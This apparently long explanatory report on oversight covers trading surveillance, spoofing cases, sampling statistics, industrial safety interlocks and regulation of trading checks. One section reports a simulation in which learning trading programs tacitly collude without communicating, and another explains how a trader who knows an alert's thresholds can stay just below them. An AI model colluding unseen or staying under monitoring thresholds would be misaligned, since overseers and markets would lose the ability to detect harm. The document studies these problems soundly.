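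There is also a dispute about privacy. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In 2025 the New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that it needed the CAT's customer codes to do its job. Without them, an investigator could not easily connect one person's orders at several brokers. But in December that year the exchanges asked for views on dropping the codes. The SEC removed names and other personal details from the CAT in January 2026.

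### How an alert finds spoofing

Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Suppose a share has buyers at $20.00 and sellers at $20.02. A trader places a genuine order to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, then offers 50,000 shares for sale at slightly higher prices. Other traders see the large supply and expect the price to fall, so one of them sells to the spoofer at $20.00. The spoofer then cancels the sell orders.

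The trick saves two cents a share, or $20. A program that repeats it 500 times a day saves $10,000.

Every one of these orders could pass a broker's checks on price, size and value. A surveillance program has to look for the sequence. Its settings might be:

| What the program compares | Setting for an alert | The spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on each side | One side at least 10 times the other | 50,000 to sell, 1,000 to buy |
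| Completed trades | Only on the smaller side | 1,000 bought, none sold |
| Cancellations | At least 90% of the larger side within five seconds of the trade | All 50,000 within two seconds |
| Repetition | At least 20 times in a day | 500 times |

Honest traders can set off the same alert. A market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, cancels most of its orders as prices move. If someone sells to it, it may infer that the price is about to fall and immediately replace its sell orders with lower-priced ones.

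US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone trades against it, so a pattern of cancelled orders alone does not settle a case. Investigators look for messages between traders, instructions to programmers, and differences in how a trader handled large and small orders. Defendants have argued that an order on an exchange is genuine because anyone can accept it until it is cancelled.

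### From the trade to the penalty

In April 2015, almost five years after the Flash Crash, US prosecutors brought the best-known spoofing case, against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from a house in London. They said that on the day of the crash, a program had kept up to $200 million of sell orders near the market price for more than two hours, changing them over 19,000 times to avoid completing a trade.

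CME had questioned some of Sarao's cancelled orders by then. But the regulators' 2010 report on the crash did not mention Sarao, and the case began with a tip from another trader who had studied the order data. Prosecutors dated the scheme from 2009 to 2014, so most of it took place after the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, and was sentenced in 2020 to a year of home confinement.

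People disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the crash. The CFTC said his orders helped create an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers. Skeptics point out that his program was off by the time of the steepest fall, and that the fund manager's algorithm was selling on a much larger scale. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not settle what caused the crash.

Between 2008 and 2016, JPMorgan's traders engaged in spoofing, placing hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders in futures on precious metals and US government bonds. The bank admitted the conduct in an agreement with prosecutors and paid $920 million in September 2020, including $172 million in gains from the spoofing.

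Surveillance had found signs of the spoofing in this case, but the bank did not stop it. The CFTC's order lists internal alerts, questions from CME and the CFTC, and a complaint from one of the bank's own traders. By Becker's condition, a $920 million payment deters a firm that expects to gain $172 million only if the chance of being caught is above about 19 percent.

Surveillance also fails when the orders never reach it. In March 2024 two US bank regulators fined JPMorgan a total of $348 million for gaps in its surveillance of at least 30 trading venues. In May the CFTC added a $200 million penalty, half of it offset by the earlier fines, because the bank had left billions of orders on one exchange out of its surveillance from 2014 to 2021. Most of these orders came from customers who traded directly through JPMorgan's connection. None of the penalties was for manipulation. The bank said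 that it had discovered the problem itself and that its review of the missing data had found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients or the market.

| Case | When it happened | First public charge or penalty | Delay from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao's orders on the day of the Flash Crash | May 2010 | April 2015 | 5 years |
| JPMorgan's spoofing | 2008 to 2016 | November 2018 (a former trader's guilty plea); September 2020 (the bank's penalty) | 10 years to the plea, 12 to the bank's penalty |
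| JPMorgan's missing surveillance | From 2014 | March 2024 | 10 years |
| Jane Street's trading in India (contested) | From January 2023 | July 2025 | 2½ years |

These cases are prominent and probably took longer than most. The delay is also longer than the time regulators took to notice, because an investigation can run for years before anyone announces it.

Evidence can still be deleted before a slow review ends. To save money, the SEC now lets the exchanges delete CAT data after three years. If JPMorgan's spoofing had been in shares and that rule had applied, the exchanges could have deleted every CAT record of it by the date of the penalty. Investigators would have needed copies made earlier, or the bank's own files.

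### India's case against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, barred four companies of the American trading firm Jane Street from the Indian market. It accused them of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. The inquiry began after press reports about a New York lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of stealing a profitable strategy that turned out to involve Indian options.

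According to SEBI, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up. Meanwhile it took much larger positions in options that would pay off if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. By SEBI's figures, on 17 January 2024 the firm made 7.35 billion rupees on the options and lost about 616 million on the shares and futures, so an analyst who looked only at the shares and futures would have seen a loss.

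Jane Street denies manipulation. It has described the trading as ordinary arbitrage, profiting from a gap between two related prices, in this case those of the options and the shares behind them. The firm told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that two earlier reviews, by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and by SEBI's own surveillance department in December 2024, had found no evidence against it (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

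Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, while SEBI's order covers trading up to March 2025. The later months might explain some of the difference, but the 17 January trades fall within both periods. If Jane Street's account of the reviews is right, officials with access to much the same trading records reached opposite conclusions within eight months.

The two sides have since argued mainly about documents. Jane Street appealed in September 2025, saying SEBI had withheld material it needed for its defense. The firm wants order logs that include times, prices, quantities and the traders on the other side, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI replied that it had handed over everything it relied on, and that the other traders' identities were irrelevant because it had not alleged collusion with them. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking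 ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd" and accused the firm of trying to delay the investigation.

On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. More than 15 months after SEBI's order, it had not ruled on whether the trading was manipulation. SEBI had let Jane Street return to the market once the firm deposited 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million), the amount of the alleged unlawful gains. The deposit protects that money while the case continues.

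### What a random sample can find

Reviewers who cannot read every record may check a random sample, as Dayos does with the tickets its AI agent handles. If a fraction p of all records are bad and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one bad record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one record in 10,000 is bad. For a 95 percent chance of finding one, the reviewer needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0001) = about 30,000 records

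A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate. The table shows the chance of finding at least one bad record:

| Records read | 1 in 100 is bad | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A reviewer who reads 300 records and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that the rate of bad actions is probably below 1 percent. If the system takes a million actions a day, almost 10,000 of them could still be bad.

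The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every bad record they see. If they miss half, they have to read 60,000 records instead of 30,000. Spoofing is even harder to detect, because a single cancelled order looks legitimate. Reviewers would need to sample larger units, such as everything one trader did in a day.

Random sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If a spoofer had placed a million deceptive orders among the CAT's 154 trillion events in 2024, a reviewer would have had to draw about 460 million events at random to have a 95 percent chance of including one of those orders.

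### Why alerts miss new methods

An alert improves the odds by choosing what people read. Take a million trader-days, meaning one trader's activity on one day, and suppose that 100 of them contain spoofing. If the alert catches 90 percent of the spoofing and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, the result is:

90 real cases + 9,999 false alarms = 10,089 alerts

Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts point to a real case, but that is about 90 times the rate in the records as a whole. For a 95 percent chance of finding a real case, a reviewer needs to check about 335 randomly chosen alerts, compared with 30,000 randomly chosen trader-days. Reading all the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one analyst.

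The advantage disappears when the method is new and unrelated to what the alert measures, because the flagged trader-days are then no more likely than any others to contain it. A trader who knows the settings can avoid the alert altogether, for example by using the method 19 times a day when the threshold is 20. The reviewer could then read all 10,089 alerts without finding that trader, whereas a random sample would have a small chance of including them.

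Once investigators understand a method, they can search for it elsewhere. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies. It said they had used futures trades to distort prices and profit from options, this time in smaller and less heavily traded shares. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) compares the pattern to the one alleged against Jane Street.

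Regulators depend heavily on outsiders to find trading methods that nobody has yet described. The Sarao case came from another trader, and the Jane Street inquiry came from a lawsuit. It is also worth reviewing a modest random sample of trades alongside the alerts, mainly to find new problems that are fairly common.

### Collusion without an agreement

Learning algorithms may cause harm that reviewers could see in the records but not punish. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulates a market in which several traders have private information about what an asset is worth. If they compete, each trades heavily on that information, and the price moves towards the true value until little profit is left. If they all hold back, the price stays further from the true value and each earns more.

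Dou, Goldstein and Ji had programs that learn by trial and error act as traders. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to restrain their trading, and kept their profits above the competitive level.

This happened in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading. The programs learned to all trade heavily for a while after an unusual price move, which might mean that one of them had traded too heavily. This wiped out the gain from trading more than the others, and human cartels use the same threat.

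When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded lightly because of a flaw in how they learned. A heavy trade sometimes coincided with bad luck and lost a lot of money. The program then gave heavy trading a low rating and stopped trying it, so it never learned that heavy trading was profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all traded too lightly, and each made more money because the others did.

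US antitrust law generally requires an agreement before it treats parallel pricing as collusion, and spoofing law requires an intent to cancel the order. Investigators who searched these programs' records would find no messages or plan, and the programs' owners might not know that anything was wrong. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) describe a similar problem in *The Agentic Regulator* with spoofing, which they say can emerge as trading agents interact.

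Regulators could judge algorithms by their results instead. Researchers running a simulation can calculate the competitive profit and compare it with what the algorithms earned, but nobody knows the competitive profit in a real market, where high earnings may also come from skill. A rule could also require firms to test their algorithms together before using them, although the firms would have to share closely guarded strategies with whoever ran the test. The simulation shows that this kind of collusion is possible, but it doesn't show that it is happening on any exchange.

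### Regulators' own AI

Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that regulators have begun to use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Software that can read messages might help investigators establish intent, which is rarely clear from order records.

Kurshan and colleagues argue that periodic reviews are too slow for AI that keeps changing. They propose that regulators run their own agents to watch for collusion and instability across many firms at once. Other software, running alongside each trading model, would enforce limits within milliseconds. No regulator has tried the whole design.

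AI can examine every record, so reviewers don't need to sample, but it still raises false alarms. At the CAT's 2024 volume, a program that wrongly flagged one event in a billion would produce about 600 false alerts every trading day.

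## How do process plants act before an operator can?

Later review works less well for refineries and fuel depots than for financial trading, where a court can still order a trader to hand back the profit after years of investigation. The first serious error at a plant may kill people, so engineers install several safeguards that act one after another, some of them automatically.

### Layers of protection

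In a plant that heats a flammable liquid in a closed vessel, the ordinary control system measures the temperature, pressure and level, and adjusts valves to keep them in their normal range. If the pressure goes above that range, an alarm sounds, and an operator is supposed to find the cause and correct it. If the pressure keeps rising, a separate safety system automatically "trips" the process, closing the feed valve and turning off the heat. The last layer is a relief valve. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, so it needs neither a computer nor electricity.

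The alarm is a soft limit. The trip is an interlock, which is a hard limit only while the people running the plant cannot switch it off.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the official inquiry into an accident at Texas City, includes an industry ranking of safeguards by reliability. Passive measures, such as keeping less of a dangerous substance on site, come first because they cannot easily fail. Emergency shutdown systems come next, and written procedures come last because they depend on people making the right decision in time, perhaps while tired or busy with something else.

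The layers vary with the hazard. When petrol spills out of an overfilled storage tank, the last layer is a bund, a wall around the tank to hold whatever escapes. A relief valve does nothing to stop this kind of spill.

### How far apart to set the limits

A safe operating limit is the highest or lowest value of a quantity, such as pressure or liquid level, at which the plant can run safely. US rules require plants to record these limits and the consequences of exceeding them. The alarm and the trip, which is an automatic shutdown, must activate before the plant reaches the design limit, where the equipment breaks or overflows, because people and valves take time to respond.

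HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, shows how to work out the spacing. In one example, a tank holds 500 cubic metres of liquid for each metre of height. It fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level can rise by 4 centimetres a minute. The tank has a roof that floats on the liquid and would hit a beam if the level passed 19.50 metres. The engineers start from that point and work down:

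| Point | Level | Time before the next point at the fastest filling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level, where the delivery should stop | 19.02 m | 5 minutes |
| Alarm | 19.22 m | 5 minutes |
| Trip | 19.42 m | 2 minutes |
| Design limit | 19.50 m | – |

In the two minutes after the trip, someone in the control room has time to close a second valve if the first fails to shut.

Another tank in the guidance has no automatic trip, only a second alarm. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and allows ten minutes for each step. The space above the second alarm must therefore hold about 180 cubic metres, compared with 40 above the automatic trip. Allowing more time for staff to react leaves less of the tank for storage, which gives the company a reason to overestimate how fast they can act.

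An operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and then do it, which may mean putting on protective clothing and walking to a valve. Operators may also hesitate if they expect criticism for stopping a delivery. HSE guidance recommends walking through the task with operators to find the minimum time it takes, then adding an allowance for confusion and delay.

Staff should also avoid using the alarm as the normal signal to stop filling, because it then becomes part of ordinary control and the plant loses a layer of protection.

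### Why the safety system has its own sensors

Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks at 15 metres while the tank is still filling. The control system leaves the valve open because the tank appears to have room. The alarm stays silent because it uses the same reading, and a trip that relied on the gauge would fail too.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires the safety system to be sufficiently separate from ordinary control. For large petrol tanks, Britain's Health and Safety Executive prefers an automatic system that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge, with its own sensor, a logic unit that determines when to act, and a valve or pump switch. Separating only the logic would achieve little, because sensors and valves typically account for most control system failures.

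Separation also makes it harder for someone to change a limit by accident. Engineers may adjust the ordinary controls to improve production, but the plant should restrict who can alter the safety system. This helps meet the earlier condition that the overseen system cannot change its own limit.

The standard grades safety systems by how often they fail when the plant needs them. A level 1 system fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and a level 2 system between 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 1,000. HSE accepts no claim above level 1 for a system that includes an operator's response. For an ordinary alarm, it tells engineers to assume a failure at least 1 time in 10, however reliable the electronics are.

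### How to calculate the risk

Engineers estimate the combined effect of the layers by multiplying their chances of failure, a method called layers of protection analysis. For a single cause:

Accidents per year = hazards per year × the chance that each layer fails, multiplied together

If several causes could lead to the same accident, engineers add up the results for each cause. They may also multiply by the chance that escaping vapour catches fire, or that anyone is close enough to be hurt.

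Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once a decade (0.1 times a year), operators miss the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100.

The interlock's chance of failure takes more work, because a broken interlock may look the same as a working one until the plant needs it. Say that it develops hidden faults at a rate, λ, of 0.01 a year, and that technicians test it every T years and repair any fault they find. Immediately after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. Just before the next test, it is about λT. The average is halfway between:

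λT/2 = 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005 with yearly tests

The expected number of accidents is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year

That is one accident in two million years. The result depends on how often technicians test the interlock:

| Testing | Chance that the interlock fails when needed | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Every four years | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
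| Never, after 20 years of use | 0.18 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The equipment is the same in every row, but testing it every four years instead of every year makes an accident four times as likely and lowers the interlock from level 2 to level 1. A limit set in the design can therefore be relied on only if someone keeps testing the equipment that enforces it. The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault and leaves the interlock working.

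### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the layers are independent, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. A common cause breaks this assumption. Suppose the pressure sensors and the relief valve all connect to the vessel through the same pipe, and on 1 dangerous occasion in 500 the pipe is blocked with solids. The alarm, the interlock and the relief valve then all fail together:

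0.1 × 1/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents per year

This is one accident in every 5,000 years instead of one in every two million. Testing the interlock more often would make almost no difference unless the test also revealed the blockage.

Adding a second sensor may help less than expected for the same reason. In an HSE example with invented failure rates, the chance that a single sensor fails is about 0.003, and the chance that two sensors both fail is about 0.0004. If the sensors failed independently, the second figure would be about 0.00001. It is higher because some faults affect both sensors.

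Human errors can also be linked. If an operator's mistake caused the problem, the simplest safe assumption is that the same operator will also respond wrongly to the alarm. Having a second person check the work may add little. If a worker opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague to check that valve, the colleague will correctly confirm that it is open and miss the mistake. The first worker may also take less care because someone else will check.

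### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Staff were restarting a unit after maintenance. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out.

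The main level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was actually at 158 feet, and its reading had been falling all morning. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for checking the level directly was too dirty to use. The tower had no interlock to stop the feed when the level was high.

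Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves protected the tower by releasing the pressure as intended, but they sent the liquid to a drum too small to hold it. From there it shot out of a stack open to the air and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The people who died were working in or near temporary offices, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

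The operators had not followed the written procedure, which told them to fill the tower only to the middle of the instrument's range. But this was normal practice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined computer records of 19 starts over five years, including the last one:

| What happened | Number of the 19 starts |
|---|---|
| The level rose above the instrument's range | 15 |
| It stayed above that range for more than an hour | 8 |
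| The level stayed within the instrument's range and the pressure within its alarm limits | 1 |

The operators filled the tower so high because they knew too little liquid could damage a furnace. BP had not trained them on the danger of overfilling. Over the 19 starts, the unit ran above its high-level alarm point for more than 50 hours and below its low-level alarm point for just over five.

BP had a program that recorded when each unit left its operating envelope, so that managers could intervene. Nobody had switched on the feature that sent them the reports, and managers said they did not know about the deviations, although the records were available to review afterwards. The program would not have flagged the overfilled tower anyway, because BP had never set an upper limit for the tower's level.

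BP emphasised afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the accident. This may well be true, but it is a weak defence of the plant's design, because the procedure was out of date, managers had tolerated departures from it for years, and the operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. After a similar accident at a Welsh refinery in 1994, HSE had recommended an automatic device to stop the feed. Such a device, with its own working sensor, could have stopped the overfilling at Texas City, which the operators were unaware of.

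### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, did have an automatic trip, but it failed nine months after the Texas City accident. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011) by the Competent Authority, the joint body through which HSE and the Environment Agency regulate major hazards.

On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to a tank that could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. The tank's three high-level alarms all relied on that gauge, so they amounted to a single layer of protection, and none of them sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves, but it also failed. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured. Nobody died, but the toll might have been much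 worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday.

The switch had a test lever, which technicians raised to imitate a full tank and then had to return to horizontal and padlock in place. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch stopped working. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they left it off. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other sites that the same mistake could disable their switches.

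Each test at Buncefield was also an opportunity to leave the switch disabled. The λT/2 formula leaves out this risk, so in it more frequent testing always makes an interlock more reliable. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping too far, which is better than an instruction because it works even if the technician forgets the padlock.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about 50 times a year. Many of these faults may have been harmless, but the depot depended on its switch far more than managers realised. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge themselves and did not always record the fault. They also used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, contrary to what the 2009 guidance recommends. When the alarms did not sound, the supervisors had no reason to look at the tank, and its display was hidden behind others on their only screen.

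The supervisors also lacked control over the pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. That increase would shorten a ten-minute margin for reacting to about six minutes. Their screen showed an emergency stop button, but nobody had connected it to the valves.

Auditors visited the depot before the accident and checked whether it had safety systems on paper, but not whether staff used them or whether they worked. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

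### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when a designer removes an independent layer of protection. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors as the Therac-25. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25 relied on software instead of those interlocks, so the program that controlled the beam was also responsible for preventing an overdose. A single fault could therefore defeat both the treatment controls and the protection.

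The manufacturer corrected individual errors as it found them, but this did not make the machine safe. In 1987 it announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that such a circuit protects against a wide range of faults. It only has to measure the beam, so its designers do not have to know which software error might make the beam too strong.

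There is less evidence about the Therac-25 than about the two industrial accidents. *Medical Devices*, a later account based on the same research, notes that there was no official investigation and that only partial information exists about how the manufacturer developed the software. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that designers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants still often replace hardware backups with software, or use software to control them.

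The standards for process plants allow programmable safety systems, subject to additional requirements. Using software in a safety system becomes dangerous when one fault can disable both the ordinary controls and the protection.

### Who may switch off an interlock?

Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock, for example to replace a faulty sensor without shutting down the plant. The two main ways are an input override, which makes the safety system ignore one sensor, and an output override, which keeps the valve from closing and so defeats every sensor that relies on that valve. HSE permits input overrides only with a good reason and rules out output overrides for tank overfill systems. It also says that staff should not use overrides while a tank is filling, and that if they find one necessary, they need strict management controls.

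Suppose a technician needs four hours to replace a high-level sensor. Someone assesses the risk and chooses a temporary safeguard, such as sending deliveries to another tank. An authorised manager signs for the sensor to be bypassed and sets a time limit. The control room displays a warning while the bypass is in place, and staff tell the next shift about it. If the work takes longer than four hours, the manager has to review the bypass instead of letting it continue. Auditors later compare the records with what staff did.

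The time limit matters because even a short bypass can add a lot to the risk. With yearly tests, the interlock in the earlier calculation has a 0.005 chance of failing when needed. If staff also bypass it for two days a year without a substitute, they add:

2 ÷ 365 = 0.0055

Those two days more than double the interlock's chance of failure.

Buncefield had much longer gaps. One busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a high-level switch. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the switch on the tank that later overflowed was not working, but they kept using the tank, and nobody fitted a new switch until 1 July. These gaps had the same effect as a bypass, but no time limit forced anyone to reconsider them. In the earlier example, an accident is 200 times as likely while the interlock is missing.

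Bypasses accumulate because they keep the plant running, and the added danger is hard to see when nothing goes wrong on most days. Each bypass can also look safe because the other layers are still there. A manager who approves one may not know that another department has approved one too. Buncefield's managers failed to consider the unreliable gauge together with the switch that often did not work, although each fault made the depot depend more on the other device.

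Shift work can make the problem worse. At Buncefield, each shift applied its own quick fix, so nobody had an overview of repeated faults. A list showing every open bypass, its age and the remaining layers of protection would help if someone had the authority to stop the plant when too many layers were missing.

### What makes plants easier to limit

Engineers can work out how fast a tank can fill from its width and the pipe's capacity, and therefore how much time an operator or valve will have to respond. A sensor can measure the level directly as a single number, and closing the inlet usually leaves the tank in a safe state while someone finds the fault. But closing a valve too quickly can cause a damaging pressure surge in the pipeline, so engineers may have to let it close slowly and set the trip level lower to allow for the delay.

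A limit on one measurable quantity can protect against harms that nobody has foreseen, if all of them depend on that quantity. Before Buncefield, experts expected a petrol overflow to cause a fire that might kill one person on the site. The explosion was far more severe, and scientists still did not fully understand it when HSE published its guidance in 2009. But a working high-level switch would have prevented it, because the petrol had to overflow before any of the damage could happen.

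Engineers still have to choose the right quantity to limit. BP had an operating limit for the pressure in the Texas City tower but none for the liquid level. In the hours before the explosion, the pressure jumped several times, and operators tried to relieve it but did not discover that the tower was filling up.

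## Do firms keep their limits when rivals are faster?

A plant manager who bypasses an interlock keeps the plant running, while a trading firm that removes a check gets its orders in ahead of firms that keep theirs. This gives it an advantage because most exchanges fill the earlier of two orders at the same price. Each firm may therefore have a reason to drop its check, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept theirs.

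### A game with two firms

Suppose two trading firms each run a check that slightly slows their orders. If both keep it, each earns $8 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm reaches the best prices first and earns $10 million, while the other earns $5 million. If both drop it, neither is faster, and customers trade less because the market has more errors, so each earns $6 million.

| | Firm B keeps the check | Firm B drops the check |
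|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the check** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 5, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A drops the check** | A earns 10, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Firm A earns more by dropping the check whatever B does. It earns $10 million instead of $8 million if B keeps the check, and $6 million instead of $5 million if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop the check and each earns $2 million less than if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

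A rule that makes both firms keep the check returns each to $8 million. Both could sensibly ask for such a rule, even though each would gain by secretly breaking it. By Becker's condition, the rule deters secret violations only if the expected penalty exceeds the $2 million a firm gains by being the only one to drop the check.

The table leaves out the damage that a firm without the check might do to itself. Whether the firm keeps the check unaided depends on how much dropping it adds to the firm's own expected losses each year:

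| Added expected loss | Result without a rule |
|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | Both firms drop the check |
| Between $1 million and $2 million | One firm drops it, and the other does better by keeping it |
| More than $2 million | Both firms keep it |

For example, if a runaway algorithm would cost the firm $50 million, the firm keeps the check only if dropping it raises the yearly chance of such an accident by more than 4 percentage points.

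The firm counts only its own losses. Suppose the same accident would cost other people $150 million, and dropping the check makes it 3 percentage points more likely. The firm's expected loss rises by $1.5 million and everyone else's by $4.5 million. If its rival keeps the check, the firm still drops its own, because it gains $2 million by doing so.

Firms that compete for years could also discourage each other from dropping the check by threatening to drop it in return. On these figures, keeping the check and earning $8 million every year is better than dropping it to earn $10 million once and $6 million a year afterwards, provided the firm values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's, as most firms do. But the threat works only if each firm can see whether the other has kept its check, and trading software is private.

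### What trading firms did

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 market participants, including trading firms, brokers, exchanges and software vendors. Their 2012 paper, *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading*, reports that most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others. The firms said they did this to save time.

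Brokers were under similar pressure. Some advertised how quickly they could check a customer's orders, and some relied on the exchange's checks and did none of their own.

Runaway algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the proprietary firms (which trade with their own money) had experienced at least one, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange. One firm added checks after its first incident, then had a second because someone introduced a new bug while fixing the old one.

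These interviews are good evidence that competition for speed leads firms to run fewer checks. They are weaker evidence that fewer checks caused the accidents, because the researchers found no clear pattern in the causes and did not report whether firms with fewer checks had more accidents. The link is clearer at the futures broker MF Global, which had removed its trading limits to make trading faster, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). In February 2008, the broker lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader placed orders outside business hours.

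Checks at an exchange avoid part of the problem because they delay everyone who trades there equally. But some exchanges run more checks or slower ones, so traders may still prefer a faster exchange. A shared check can also make firms careless about their own checks. The brokers that relied on exchanges' checks were taking a risk. One exchange told the researchers that it could spot an algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that slowly built up a large position.

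People at every stage of the trading process told the Chicago Fed that they looked to regulators to set good practice and monitor whether firms followed it. One would expect this if firms are willing to run a check but afraid to be the only ones doing it.

### The SEC's level playing field

The SEC had used this reasoning in 2010 to justify the Market Access Rule, which banned unchecked access to exchanges. Some brokers had refused to offer such access because they thought it was too dangerous. The SEC warned that, without a rule, competition could force them to offer it anyway. Under the rule, all brokers would face the same requirements, which the SEC called "a level playing field".

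The same requirements can still take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The SEC's figure for average running costs, $82,000 a year, is 8 percent of revenue for a broker that takes in $1 million and less than 0.1 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Small brokers can save money by buying a ready-made system, but they may have to raise their prices or give up the business.

Several firms told the SEC that the rule would drive small traders out and leave customers with fewer brokers to choose from. The SEC accepted that this might happen and that customers might pay more, but judged that ending unchecked access was worth it. By its definition, only about 21 of the 1,375 affected brokers were small, although it expected the rule to impose costs on medium-sized brokers too.

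### The CFTC's change of course

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed a more detailed rule for futures trading, called Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to run kill switches and limits on order size, price and the number of messages. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC and show it their source code without a subpoena.

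Most firms already seemed to have the controls. The CFTC cited an industry survey in which all 26 responding firms limited order size, 25 limited messages, and 24 used price limits or trading pauses. The CFTC wanted a rule mainly for the few firms without such controls, and to prevent a "race to the bottom" in which firms gave up controls to save money or time.

The Mercatus Center's *The Potential Effects of Reg AT*, a comment from a free-market research group, objected that the CFTC had given no evidence of such a race. It argued that a firm has enough reason to be careful when one mistake can destroy it, and that reckless firms are the least likely to worry about breaking a rule.

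The survey is weaker evidence against a race than it looks, because it covered only trade group members who chose to reply, and a firm could truthfully answer that it limits order size while exempting its fastest strategies. Most firms that built their own systems had described a similar practice to the Chicago Fed. Fear of ruin also does too little to deter a firm that lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. The Chicago Fed reported that in 2003 a US trading firm became insolvent 16 seconds after an employee switched on an algorithm, and took 47 minutes to find out.

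The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016, but the industry still found it too detailed and expensive. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that it would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, while futures trading had since grown by more than half (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020).

The replacement, set out in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), applies directly only to exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, run pre-trade controls on every electronic order, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. They comply if their measures are "reasonably designed", and the principles set no thresholds. The commissioners adopted the principles in December 2020 by four votes to one, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC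 Electronic Trading Rules* (2020).

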